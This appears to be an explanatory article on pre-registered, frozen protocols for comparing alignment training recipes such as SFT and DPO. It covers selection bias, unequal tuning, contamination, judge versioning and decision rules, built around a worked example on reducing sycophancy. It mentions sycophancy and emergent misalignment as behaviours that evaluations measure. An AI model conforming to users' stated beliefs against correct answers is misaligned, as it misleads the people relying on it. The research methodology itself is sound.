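# Pre-registered, frozen evaluation protocols for comparing alignment training recipes

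## What is being compared, and what does the frozen design require?

A pre-registered, frozen evaluation protocol is a study design for comparing alignment training recipes, which are methods of training a language model to behave as its developers or users intend. Before adjusting any of the recipes, researchers record in a dated document which model they will start from, which tests they will run and which score will decide the comparison. They measure the model before and after training, and they leave one last test unused until the final models exist. Recording a plan before seeing results is a practice taken from clinical trials and psychology, while the use of a reserved final test comes from machine learning.

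### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which software runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Further training produces more checkpoints, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run as a numbered series of them, beginning with the model before the intervention.

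Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model has trained on, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the usual post-training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a collection of prompts with good answers. It trains the model to imitate those answers by raising their probability, token by token, using the same kind of prediction objective as pretraining.

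Preference optimisation uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicted human preference, and then use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a fixed reference copy of the model as the baseline. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO avoids the work of generating new answers during fine-tuning, which PPO requires.

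Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that includes PPO. The model writes its own answers, a scorer assigns each a reward, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that receive higher rewards. The scorer can be a learned model or a fixed rule. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, uses a fixed rule to check the answer, which suits tasks such as mathematics problems.

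### What a recipe includes

A method's name describes only a small part of a training run. The reinforcement learning stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and judges each against the others in its group. The stage also uses a particular open reward model, the prompts but not the human labels from a public preference dataset, and a length penalty that lowers the reward for an over-long answer only when that reward is positive. Another team could report that it "used GRPO" without sharing any of these other choices.

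Some of the choices are software defaults that few readers would think to ask about. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same examples with the same settings. It notes that its training software sums the losses over tokens, while most software averages them. A default like that can change how much long answers count in training.

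A recipe is everything that defines one way of training a model for alignment: the data, the objective, the hyperparameters (settings chosen by researchers rather than learned in training, such as the learning rate), the order of the stages and the stopping rule. Order is included because recipes often run several methods in sequence. The Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* adapted, runs SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An experiment described as "SFT against DPO" therefore compares one SFT recipe with one DPO recipe, and comparing the two methods in general would take many more such experiments.

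### Scores, judges and seeds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers, and a metric is the resulting number, such as the percentage correct. When no answer key can settle whether an answer is good, researchers often use a model judge, a second language model that grades answers according to written instructions. The score also depends on details that a benchmark's name does not specify, such as the exact wording of the prompts, how randomly tokens are sampled, and the version of the judge. An evaluation suite therefore consists of the benchmarks, prompts, sampling settings, judges and scoring code.

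A recipe's score also depends on the training seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a slightly different model and usually a slightly different score, so one run per recipe may not be enough to tell whether a recipe is better or just had a lucky seed.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to divide data in machine learning. Researchers fit several candidate models to a training set, pick the one that scores best on a separate validation set, and then assess it on a test set, which they should use "once and only once". Comparisons of recipes need the same separation, but they usually use whole benchmarks instead of parts of one dataset. The development suite, which corresponds to the validation set,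 consists of the benchmarks whose scores researchers may consult while they tune. The sealed final test is an evaluation that nobody who tunes a recipe sees or scores against. The two have to be different because a score that has guided the tuning tends to overstate how well the recipe works.

### The design in time order

Suppose a research group wants to reduce sycophancy in an open model with seven billion weights (a "7B" model) and is considering two recipes. Wang and colleagues define sycophancy as a model's tendency to conform to a user's stated belief or preference. Recipe A is SFT on synthetic conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer and the assistant politely stands by it. Recipe B is DPO on pairs of replies to the same kind of objection, with the reply that stands by the answer marked as preferred and the one that gives way as rejected. Both are plausible, since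 Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted synthetic data reduced sycophancy. They also cite work which found that human raters sometimes favour sycophantic answers, which is a good reason for the group to construct the pairs for recipe B itself instead of collecting them from raters.

Before any tuning, the group writes a plan and has a third party time-stamp it. The plan specifies the starting checkpoint (the exact saved weights from which both recipes will begin) and the development suite, including its exact prompts and judge. It also specifies the primary metric, the single score that will decide the comparison. Here, that is the percentage of questions on which the model keeps a correct answer after the user disputes it. The plan also sets a capability floor, which limits how much general ability the model may lose, for example, two points on a test of general knowledge.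 Without a floor, a recipe could win by producing a model that never changes its answers. A colleague who takes no part in the tuning prepares and keeps the sealed final test, which uses new questions and other forms of social pressure. The plan is then frozen, meaning that the group may change it only by an amendment that it reports.

The group runs the development suite on the starting checkpoint of the 7B model so that it can calculate how much each recipe changes the score. For example, if the model keeps its correct answer on 55 per cent of the questions at the start and on 75 per cent after recipe A, the recipe has gained 20 points.

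Each recipe gets the same tuning budget, perhaps twenty trial runs. The group varies the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and, for DPO, the setting that controls how far the model can drift from its reference copy, then picks the combination with the best development scores. The group can't specify the winning settings in advance, since tuning is how it finds them. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) suggests declaring the range of settings under consideration, or the procedure for choosing among them.

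Once the settings are fixed, the group trains each of the two recipes afresh from the starting checkpoint with, say, five seeds, producing ten final models. Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers complete a second form at this stage, before testing. The form would include the final method, hyperparameters and seeds, any changes to the original plan, and whether anyone has already had access to the test data.

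The colleague opens the sealed test once, running it on all ten models and on the starting checkpoint to supply the "before" score. If recipe B led by eight points on the development suite and leads by two here, the study's result is a two-point lead, with whatever uncertainty the spread across seeds implies. The group does not retrain after seeing the scores, which is harder than it sounds. Hofman and colleagues tried out their protocol on six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions and asked each what they would do about a disappointing test score. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, although the researchers had just explained the protocol. Six students on an artificial task are thin evidence of how common the habit is, but their answers show that a form alone may not get the idea across.

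The evaluation will probably deviate from the plan in some way. For example, a run may crash, or the company behind the model judge may withdraw the version in use halfway through. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, regard such deviations as normal and ask only that the final report state them clearly and give the reasons.

This kind of comparison measures behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that training could produce the same drop in an unwanted behaviour by removing the mechanism behind it, building a competing one, or merely weakening the original mechanism's influence on the output. The sealed test cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

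### Where the parts come from

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s, and according to Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, the original purpose was to help recruit patients. Concern about unpublished results came later. Fernández-González (2023), in *Registering transparency*, traces the first call for a register covering all of medicine to a letter of 1977. He credits John Simes with first demonstrating the problem in 1986, when Simes pooled trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer from the published literature and, separately, from registered trials, and got different results.

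The United States opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Registration became hard to avoid after 2004, when New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding unfavourable findings about the antidepressant Paxil in children. That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its eleven member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it. For trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required registration by the time the first patients enrolled. The entry had to state the hypothesis and the primary outcome measure, from which the primary metric derives. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held over 400,000 studies by May 2022.

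Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, during a crisis over findings that other laboratories could not reproduce. Preregistration, as they call it, is a time-stamped statement of hypotheses, measurements and analysis, made before the results exist. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) explain that its purpose is to separate predictions from "postdictions", explanations formed after seeing the data. In a stricter variant, the registered report, a journal peer-reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome. The psychology journal *Cortex* adopted this format in 2013, though Wiseman and colleagues found that a small parapsychology journal had used a version of it from 1976.

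Machine learning tried the stricter variant, the registered report, first. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers held a pre-registration workshop in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Researchers submitted an experimental protocol without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers on subjects from object detection to Atari games, but none of the titles concerns alignment training. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the second edition, held in 2021. Hofman and colleagues object to the name "pre-registration" because the workshops tried out registered reports. The distinction matters in practice because a registered report needs qualified reviewers who are willing to assess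 a plan, while a preregistration needs only someone to timestamp it.

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, preregistration was close to unknown when van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed it in 2021. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, and found four papers that mentioned the practice, two of which shared a preregistration. Their questions for an NLP experiment apply to recipes almost unchanged: what the hypotheses are, what varies between conditions, which parameter settings the researchers will use, and how they will measure the outcome, split the data and analyse the results. Two years later, Hofman and colleagues added the idea of making one record before training and another before testing. They also suggested that researchers commit the forms to the code repository they already use, where each version has a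 date. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of ways to shrink language models, did much the same, placing each plan in a public repository as a plain-text file before the pilot run.

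## Why does tuning against the scoring benchmarks distort a comparison?

Using the same scores to tune recipes and to compare them can bias the result in four ways. The winning score is partly luck. A recipe that got more tries had more chances to be lucky. A recipe's training data may share prompts, authors or a judge with the test. Researchers who have already seen the results can pick the checkpoint or metric that suits the recipe they favour. All four can happen without bad faith, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

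### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose the development suite in the sycophancy example has 200 questions, and one variant of recipe A (the recipe with one combination of settings) has a true success rate of 50 per cent, meaning it would keep its correct answer on half of all possible questions of this kind. Its score on a particular 200 will usually miss 50 per cent by a few points, because some sets contain more of the questions it handles well. The typical miss is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve it.

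A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several is probably too high. If the group trains five equally good variants and keeps the top scorer, it selects for positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overstatement is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of variants. That expected maximum is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty. The best of five should therefore look about 4 points better than it is, and the best of twenty about 6.6 points better, although every variant has a true rate of 50 per cent.

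The independence assumption would hold if the group scored each variant on its own fresh set of 200 questions, but in practice all the variants answer the same ones. If the set happens to be easy, every score rises together. Only error specific to one variant can push it ahead of the rest, so the bias is smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this part of the error as having a standard error of √(d/2n) for equally good variants, where d is the share of questions that one of two variants gets right and the other gets wrong. Variants of one recipe start from the same checkpoint and often agree. If any two of them differ on a fifth of the questions, the relevant standard error falls from 3.5 points to 2.2, and the best of five looks 2.6 points too good instead of 4.1. Differences between training seeds increase the bias, since each variant has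 its own seed.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the top scorer probably is better than average, but by less than the difference in scores. If true quality varies between variants about as much as the measurement error does, about half of the top scorer's apparent lead is luck.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on public leaderboards by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each subset and measuring how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The largest figure came from a benchmark with 50 tasks, whose scores could barely separate its 19 models. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, they put the overstatement at 0.90 points.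 The record there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than that amount. These estimates cover only the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, so re-running the models or the judge would add further variation. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from sampling noise.

Hu and Tang observed the same effect inside a tuning loop. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a task, scored four rewrites per round on a small selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They tuned prompts, not weights, so they weren't comparing training recipes, but the keep-the-best step is the same. Their preregistered study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. When the selection set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points above accuracy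 on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Some of the reported progress was not real. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 selection items reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

The formula predicts the average overstatement better than the overstatement in individual settings. For the first rewrites that the 16-item loops accepted, a version of the model that allows for the accept-or-reject step predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. But in one setting it predicted 5.9 points and they observed 1.9, and in another it predicted 7.0 and they observed 12.9. A group therefore has to score the chosen variants again on fresh questions, which is one purpose of the sealed final test, rather than subtract the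 expected bias from its development scores.

### More tries for one recipe than for the other

If both recipes had the same number of equally noisy tries, the luck in their best scores would roughly cancel. It often won't, because researchers tend to spend more time on the recipe they invented. Suppose the group tries twenty variants of recipe B, its own idea, and only five of recipe A. All 25 variants are equally good. The expected overstatement, in points, is then:

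| Variants tried | Independent errors | Any two variants differ on a fifth of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (recipe A) | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 20 (recipe B) | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Expected lead of recipe B | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A lead of 2.5 points is large enough to publish, and here it comes entirely from unequal tuning.

Fresh test questions remove this false lead, but they don't make unequal tuning fair. Suppose the variants' true quality has the same spread as the scoring errors, the errors are independent, and both recipes have the same average quality. Recipe B's expected lead then grows to 3.5 points. A sealed test would remove the half that comes from luck and leave a true lead of about 1.8 points, which exists because twenty tries find better settings than five do. That lead doesn't show which recipe is better, because recipe A would probably have caught up with fifteen more tries. The group therefore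 needs a rule for equal tuning as well as a sealed test.

Equal budgets can also be too small. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied policy learning, in which software learns to choose actions in simulated control tasks, and gave every pairing of algorithm and dataset 200 hyperparameter trials. In the continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the number of trials after the scores had begun to level off. A budget large enough to find good settings for every method can therefore be too small to show which method is best. The choice of hyperparameters also moved scores more than the choice of seed in 92 per cent of the pairings, or 83 per cent without outliers. Alignment recipes may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt a comparison that ran many seeds and tried only two or three settings.

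The people running the comparison may not notice the inequality. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which examines software that selects and tunes models automatically, describes a comparison in which three systems had the same nominal time budget. The budget was a hard limit for two of them, but the third, the researchers' own, checked it only between steps and so could run over. Reporting the time each system actually used would have exposed the problem.

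### Training data and test from the same source

The distortions described so far come from chance, and larger tests reduce them. When training data and test questions share a source, the resulting advantage does not shrink as questions are added. If the conversations in recipe A use the same templates for user objections as the development suite, the model may learn to recognise the templates. If the group uses the suite's model judge to label the preference pairs for recipe B, DPO will train the model towards answers that judge scores highly, including longer answers if its scores favour length. Shared authors can create a subtler advantage, because people who write both the training answers and the test apply the same idea of a good answer to both.

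*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a case in which people from the same teams wrote both the training data and the test prompts. Seven experts in three teams wrote and selected data for aligning a model with a framework based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. The researchers added all three teams' data to an existing post-training pipeline to train a single model, then compared it with a baseline from the same pipeline without that data. The three team leads wrote 50 new test prompts each and judged the answers to all 150 without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the model trained with the added data in 51.3 per cent of judgements and the baseline in 14.4 per cent. The rest were ties or cases in which both answers failed.

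The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each lead preferred the trained model.

| Judge | Own prompts | Others' prompts | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 64 | 21 | 64 | 18 | 24 |
| Team 2's lead | 44 | 65 | 94 | 44 | 36 |
| Team 3's lead | 62 | 60 | 82 | 38 | 62 |
| All three leads | – | – | 80 | 33 | 41 |

Only Team 1's lead appeared to have a strong home advantage, preferring the trained model 64 per cent of the time on their own prompts and 21 per cent on other people's. Team 2's lead preferred it more often on other people's prompts, and Team 3's lead showed almost no difference. The researchers also trained a second model on the teams' preference pairs. The figures for Team 1's lead were again 64 and 21 per cent, but they were 31 and 59 for Team 2's and 42 and 58 for Team 3's.

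The results for the separate prompt sets explain most of the gap. The trained model did very well on Team 1's prompts with all three judges, and Team 1's own lead was the least favourable to it. This might be because Team 1 contributed 47 per cent of the fine-tuning answers, but Team 2 contributed 38 per cent and its prompts produced the lowest win rate. Favouritism is also possible, since the leads of Teams 2 and 3 each judged the trained model more favourably on their own prompts than either colleague did. After a simple adjustment for how generous each judge was and how well the model did on each prompt set, the leads' figures for their own prompts are 0, 4 and 12 points higher than expected for Teams 1, 2 and 3. With 50 prompts in each cell, differences of that size could easily be chance. Sencar and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the judges.

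The study shows that results depend heavily on who writes the test. The same model beat the same baseline on 80 per cent of judgements with one team's prompts and 33 per cent with another's, although all three teams worked from a common framework. The study can't show how the model would do with outsiders, because everyone who wrote test prompts or judged answers had also helped to produce the training data. Finding that out requires a test written by someone who wrote none of the training data; sealing a test written by the same people would not be enough. The trained model's answers were also longer, averaging 340 words against the baseline's 152, and longer answers won more often. The framework asks for context and explanation, so the extra length may be part of what the experts wanted, or they may have rewarded length itself.

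### Choosing the checkpoint or the metric afterwards

Scores usually rise and fall during a training run. Reporting the checkpoint with the highest test score is another way of taking the best of several noisy numbers, and it favours recipes whose scores fluctuate more.

Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, measured the effect this choice can have. Their study comes from outside alignment, in graph anomaly detection, where software looks for unusual members of a network, such as accounts used for fraud. They compared three detection methods on seven networks, with identical data splits and ten seeds for each. They recorded 40 predictions before the runs that tested them, and 12 were false.

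The researchers chose a score from each run in two ways. The first rule took the test score at the epoch (a pass through the training data) with the best test result, which they believe is how earlier results in the field were obtained. The second took the test score at the epoch that did best on separate validation data, which is the only rule a user could follow in practice. The score was AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal member. Changing only the rule changed the leading method on two of the seven networks. On one of them, Computers, the researchers' own method, OUTPOST, led a rival, NSReg, by 0.014 under the first rule and trailed it by 0.014 under the second. Only the lead was statistically significant, so the second rule leaves the order of the two methods uncertain rather than showing that NSReg is better. On the other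 network, Photo, none of the differences between OUTPOST and its rivals was significant under either rule.

Reporting OUTPOST's scores from the epoch with the best test result inflated them by 0.045 to 0.080 on three networks where the benchmark's makers had relabelled rare categories as anomalies. With scores selected this way, 13 of the 14 differences between OUTPOST and its rivals across all seven networks were smaller than 0.045. On the three networks with real fraud labels, the inflation was only 0.002 to 0.014. The amount of inflation therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and these numbers can't be applied to language models.

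Choosing the epoch with the best test score can also make a component of a method look useful when it mainly makes training less stable. On Photo, one part of OUTPOST together with a related filter appeared to add 0.038 when the epoch was chosen this way. When the epoch was chosen on validation data, the gain was 0.015 and no longer significant. The difference came from larger swings between epochs, which produced higher peaks in the test score.

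Changing the metric could also change the winner. On the Computers dataset, under the validation rule, NSReg led on AUC-ROC, while OUTPOST led narrowly on AUC-PR, a related measure that puts more weight on finding rare cases. Both metrics are respectable, so a researcher who had already seen the results could defend either choice. Naming the primary metric and the stopping rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing them to suit the results.

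A rule set in advance still has to account for the noise in the scores. Hossain and colleagues had decided to change a hyperparameter from its default only if another setting beat it by more than 0.002 on validation data, averaged over three seeds. The standard error of such a difference was 0.004 to 0.008, so the threshold was within the noise. When they re-tested three of the selected settings with ten seeds, two of the three advantages vanished or reversed. Requiring a lead of at least one standard error would have kept the default every time, but it would also have rejected the one change that was a real improvement.

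## What is written down before tuning starts, and what makes it binding?

Much of the distortion in a comparison comes from choices that researchers can make after seeing scores. Writing those choices down first helps only if the record covers everything that could change the result and readers can tell that the record came first. Covering everything is hard because many choices are in software settings and scoring code, which researchers rarely think of as part of a hypothesis.

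### Questions, prompts and scoring code

A reasonable starting point is the general-purpose form from AsPredicted, a public registry, which Van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce. On it, researchers state whether any data exist already, which observations they will exclude and how many they will collect. Stating the number in advance guards against optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until the results suit them. In a comparison of recipes, this would mean training extra seeds until the favoured recipe is ahead.

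The form doesn't cover everything that matters for a language model. In the sycophancy example, the group still has to decide where to get the correct answers that the user disputes. If it scores each model only on the questions that model first answers correctly, every model faces a different set. A recipe that damages the model's knowledge could then score better, because only easy questions would remain. If the group supplies the first answers itself, every model faces the same disputes, but the models are tested on answers they did not write. Either choice is defensible, but the group has to make it before seeing scores. By then it also has to fix the benchmark version, the list of questions, the exact prompts, the randomness of sampling and the maximum length of an answer.

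Answer length and the code that extracts the answer can by themselves decide a comparison. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran language models under different prompts, token limits and reasoning settings, and counted any answer their code could not read as wrong. With 512 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, Qwen3-14B gave readable answers to almost none of 3,942 questions about ageing and survival. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, its accuracy rose from about zero to 20 per cent, entirely because more answers were readable. In the same study, a stricter version of the scoring code reversed one of 13 registered verdicts.

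Freezing the evaluation code also preserves any bugs in it. Xu and Chen began their work after an earlier search for better settings reported a gain that held up on fresh questions. An audit then found that the software had been sending the model each question's reference answer, formatted as an earlier reply. The test on fresh questions used the same software, so it could not expose the error. Before freezing a suite, the group should therefore compare the number of tokens it sends with the number it meant to send, and check what score a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

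The record should also name the hardware. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much training changes a model's internal activity, and compared that change with the difference between two runs of the same recipe. At first, the effect of DPO seemed to grow with training. No runs out of four changed the model more than a rerun would after 12 training steps, but two did after 29 steps and all four did after 60. However, the researchers had made some of the measurements on different types of graphics processor. When they repeated them all on one type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. Verdicts on written answers can be less sensitive to hardware. Xu and Chen found that switching to a second processor changed 58 per cent of one model's outputs, but none of the verdicts on them.

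### The judge

The phrase "scored by a model judge" leaves out which model is the judge and what score counts as misaligned. Two papers borrow a scoring method from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used GPT-4o as the judge and counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, used GPT-5.6 Luna and counted an answer as misaligned if its misalignment score was 70 or more. The thresholds are nearly mirror images, but readers still can't compare the two papers' misalignment rates directly, because the judges may grade the same answer differently.

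The choice of which answers to exclude can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Nghiem and colleagues exclude refusals, incoherent answers and answers consisting of code, and label a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of the remaining answers are misaligned. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 5 are misaligned and 20 are refusals, its misalignment rate is 5 per cent with refusals included in the total and 6.25 per cent with them excluded. A recipe that made the model refuse more often could therefore push it over the threshold without adding any misaligned answers.

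The record needs to include the judge's full version name, because "GPT-4o" has referred to several dated versions. It also needs to include the grading instructions, the judge's sampling settings and the code that turns its reply into a score.

If the company that hosts the judge withdraws it partway through grading, the group must not grade the remaining models with its successor, because differences between the judges would then affect the comparison between recipes. Instead, the group should save every answer, grade all the models in one batch and name a reserve judge in advance. If the first judge is withdrawn before the batch is complete, the reserve regrades everything, including the answers from the starting checkpoint. An open model whose weights the group has stored is a safe reserve, though it may be a weaker grader.

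Xu and Chen had written a rule of this kind for replacing a graphics processor. When their account ran out of money and their rented machine shut down, they repeated 900 earlier calls per model on the replacement. Every output was identical, so they continued. Two different judges will never agree that closely, so the group should have both grade a sample of answers before the freeze and state how much disagreement it will accept.

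### A win, a tie or no answer

A decision rule has to cover every possible result. Xu and Chen tested whether a simple setting was "not meaningfully worse" than a more elaborate one, with a margin of five points. The claim held if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy was above −5 points and failed if the whole interval was below −5. Otherwise the result was inconclusive.

For the two sycophancy recipes, the group could declare a win if the whole confidence interval for the difference is beyond a margin in one recipe's favour, and a tie if the whole interval is within that margin on either side of zero. Any other result is inconclusive because the data can't distinguish a tie from a win. The number of seeds determines whether this rule is usable. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points and each recipe has n seeds, a 95 per cent interval extends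 about t × s × √(2/n) on either side of the observed difference, where t comes from the t-distribution. With a standard deviation of two points and five seeds, that is 2.31 × 2 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.9 points.

A margin of three points would then be a poor choice, because a recipe would need a lead of 5.9 points to win, and the group could declare a tie only if the observed difference was less than a tenth of a point. Ten seeds per recipe would shrink the interval to plus or minus 1.9 points and allow a tie with a difference of up to 1.1 points. With five seeds and a margin of five points, a lead of two points would be a tie. The margin should reflect how large a difference would matter to someone choosing a recipe, so if three points would matter, the group needs more seeds. The interval covers only the variation between runs, not the additional variation from using a different set of questions.

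The number of seeds also limits how strong the evidence can be. The clearest possible result is that every run of one recipe beats every run of the other. Chen and colleagues show that if the recipes are equivalent, so that the labels on the runs are interchangeable, the probability of this result is at most 2(n!)²/(2n)! with n seeds per recipe. That is 1 in 10 with three seeds, 1 in 35 with four and 1 in 126 with five. A group that plans three seeds can work out beforehand that even the clearest result won't reach the usual 5 per cent level on this test.

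Chen and colleagues also planned for an inconclusive experiment. Before training any of their DPO runs, they wrote down four possible outcomes: the effect stands out from the variation between reruns, it doesn't, the measurement is too insensitive to tell, or there is too little data. To rule out insensitivity, they required DPO to change the model by more than the "width" of the variation between SFT runs. They later noticed that "width" could mean the full range or a 95 per cent interval. The change was at least six times the larger of the two, so it met the requirement under either definition. If it had fallen between them, they would have had to choose a definition after seeing the data.

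A clear rule can still specify the wrong comparison. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, that a question has no available answer. They predicted that a classifier trained on questions nobody can answer would work better on similar questions than on maths problems with missing information. The prediction held in all six models, but the registered rule removed clues based on word choice from only one side of the comparison. With those clues removed from both sides, the prediction held in four. The researchers reported both counts, which is the right response to a flawed rule. The registered result should stay, with the better comparison beside it, labelled as a later addition.

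### A specimen plan

The group's plan can fit on one page if it points to files for the prompts and code. It identifies each file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Recipe B (DPO) keeps more correct answers than recipe A (SFT). |
| Already seen | 50 practice questions, used to test the code; no results from either recipe. |
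| Starting checkpoint | One 7B model, identified by the hash of its weights. |
| Development suite | Version 1, 200 listed questions; first answer supplied; the user disputes it once. |
| Generation | Prompt file and hash; most likely token at each step; at most 500 tokens; named processor and software versions. |
| Judge | One dated version; instructions and hash; replies "kept", "abandoned" or "unclear"; named reserve. |
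| Exclusions | None. Unclear, empty and cut-off answers count as abandoned. |
| Primary metric | Percentage kept on the sealed final test, averaged over questions and then over seeds. |
| Capability floors | Loses at most 2 points on general knowledge and at most 5 points on accepting valid corrections; otherwise the recipe can't win. |
| Tuning | 20 trials per recipe; the highest development score wins. |
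| Final runs | Seeds 1 to 5 for each recipe; a crashed run restarts with the same seed; no extra seeds. |
| Decision | Win: whole 95% interval beyond 5 points. Tie: whole interval between −5 and 5. Otherwise inconclusive. |
| Sealed final test | 400 questions held by a colleague; only the file's hash appears here. |
| Amendments | Dated, with the reason and what the group had seen; none after the sealed test opens. |
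| Other analyses | Allowed, and labelled exploratory. |

The floor on valid corrections is there because a model that never changes its answers could still pass a test of general knowledge. The test for this floor uses questions where the supplied answer is wrong and the user's correction is right.

### Where the record is kept

A plan in the researchers' own repository is the easiest kind of record to make. Each saved version, or commit, has a hash and a date, so a reader can see exactly what the plan contained. The date is weaker evidence than the hash because it comes from the researchers' own computer, and they can rewrite the history before publishing it.

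Kamiński and colleagues are unusually open about these limits. They list 13 rules, with when they committed each one and when they got its first result. They committed one rule at 11:34 and got its first result at 11:35. They explain that the code was often ready and only the rule remained to be written, and note that their record "establishes order, not independence".

What the researchers knew when they wrote a rule matters more than how long they waited before starting the run. A gap of one minute isn't suspicious in itself, since a researcher who has seen no results can write a rule and start the run straight away. Waiting a month would be no better if the researcher had already tried the analysis in private. Eight of the 13 rules date from at least two months after the study's first results, so they can't count as predictions made without knowing how the classifiers behaved. The specimen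 therefore has a line for what the group has already seen.

A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), gives the plan a date that the researchers don't control. Registration doesn't improve a bad plan, though, or show whether the researchers had already run experiments. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could register a finished study, or register several plans and publish only the one that worked.

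Of the three, only a registered report brings in outside criticism before the experiment. A reviewer might have spotted the uneven comparison in Kamiński and colleagues' rule, or asked what "width" meant in Chen and colleagues' plan. However, the group has to wait for the reviews before it can start. For most comparisons of recipes, a public registry is a sensible minimum, because it takes little more work than a commit and removes the doubt about the date. A registered report makes more sense when the training runs are too expensive to repeat.

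### Amendments and deviations

An amendment openly changes the plan before the work it affects, while a deviation departs from the plan as it stands. Either can be harmless, but readers can judge that only if they know what the researchers had seen at the time. For example, Xu and Chen froze the plan for their first study before running any of the questions that counted toward its results, but after a pilot on 700 other questions. The pilot had already revealed the likely direction of two of their four hypotheses. After seeing the pilot results, they twice changed the set of primary comparisons for one of those hypotheses. They disclose all of this, so readers can give those predictions less weight.

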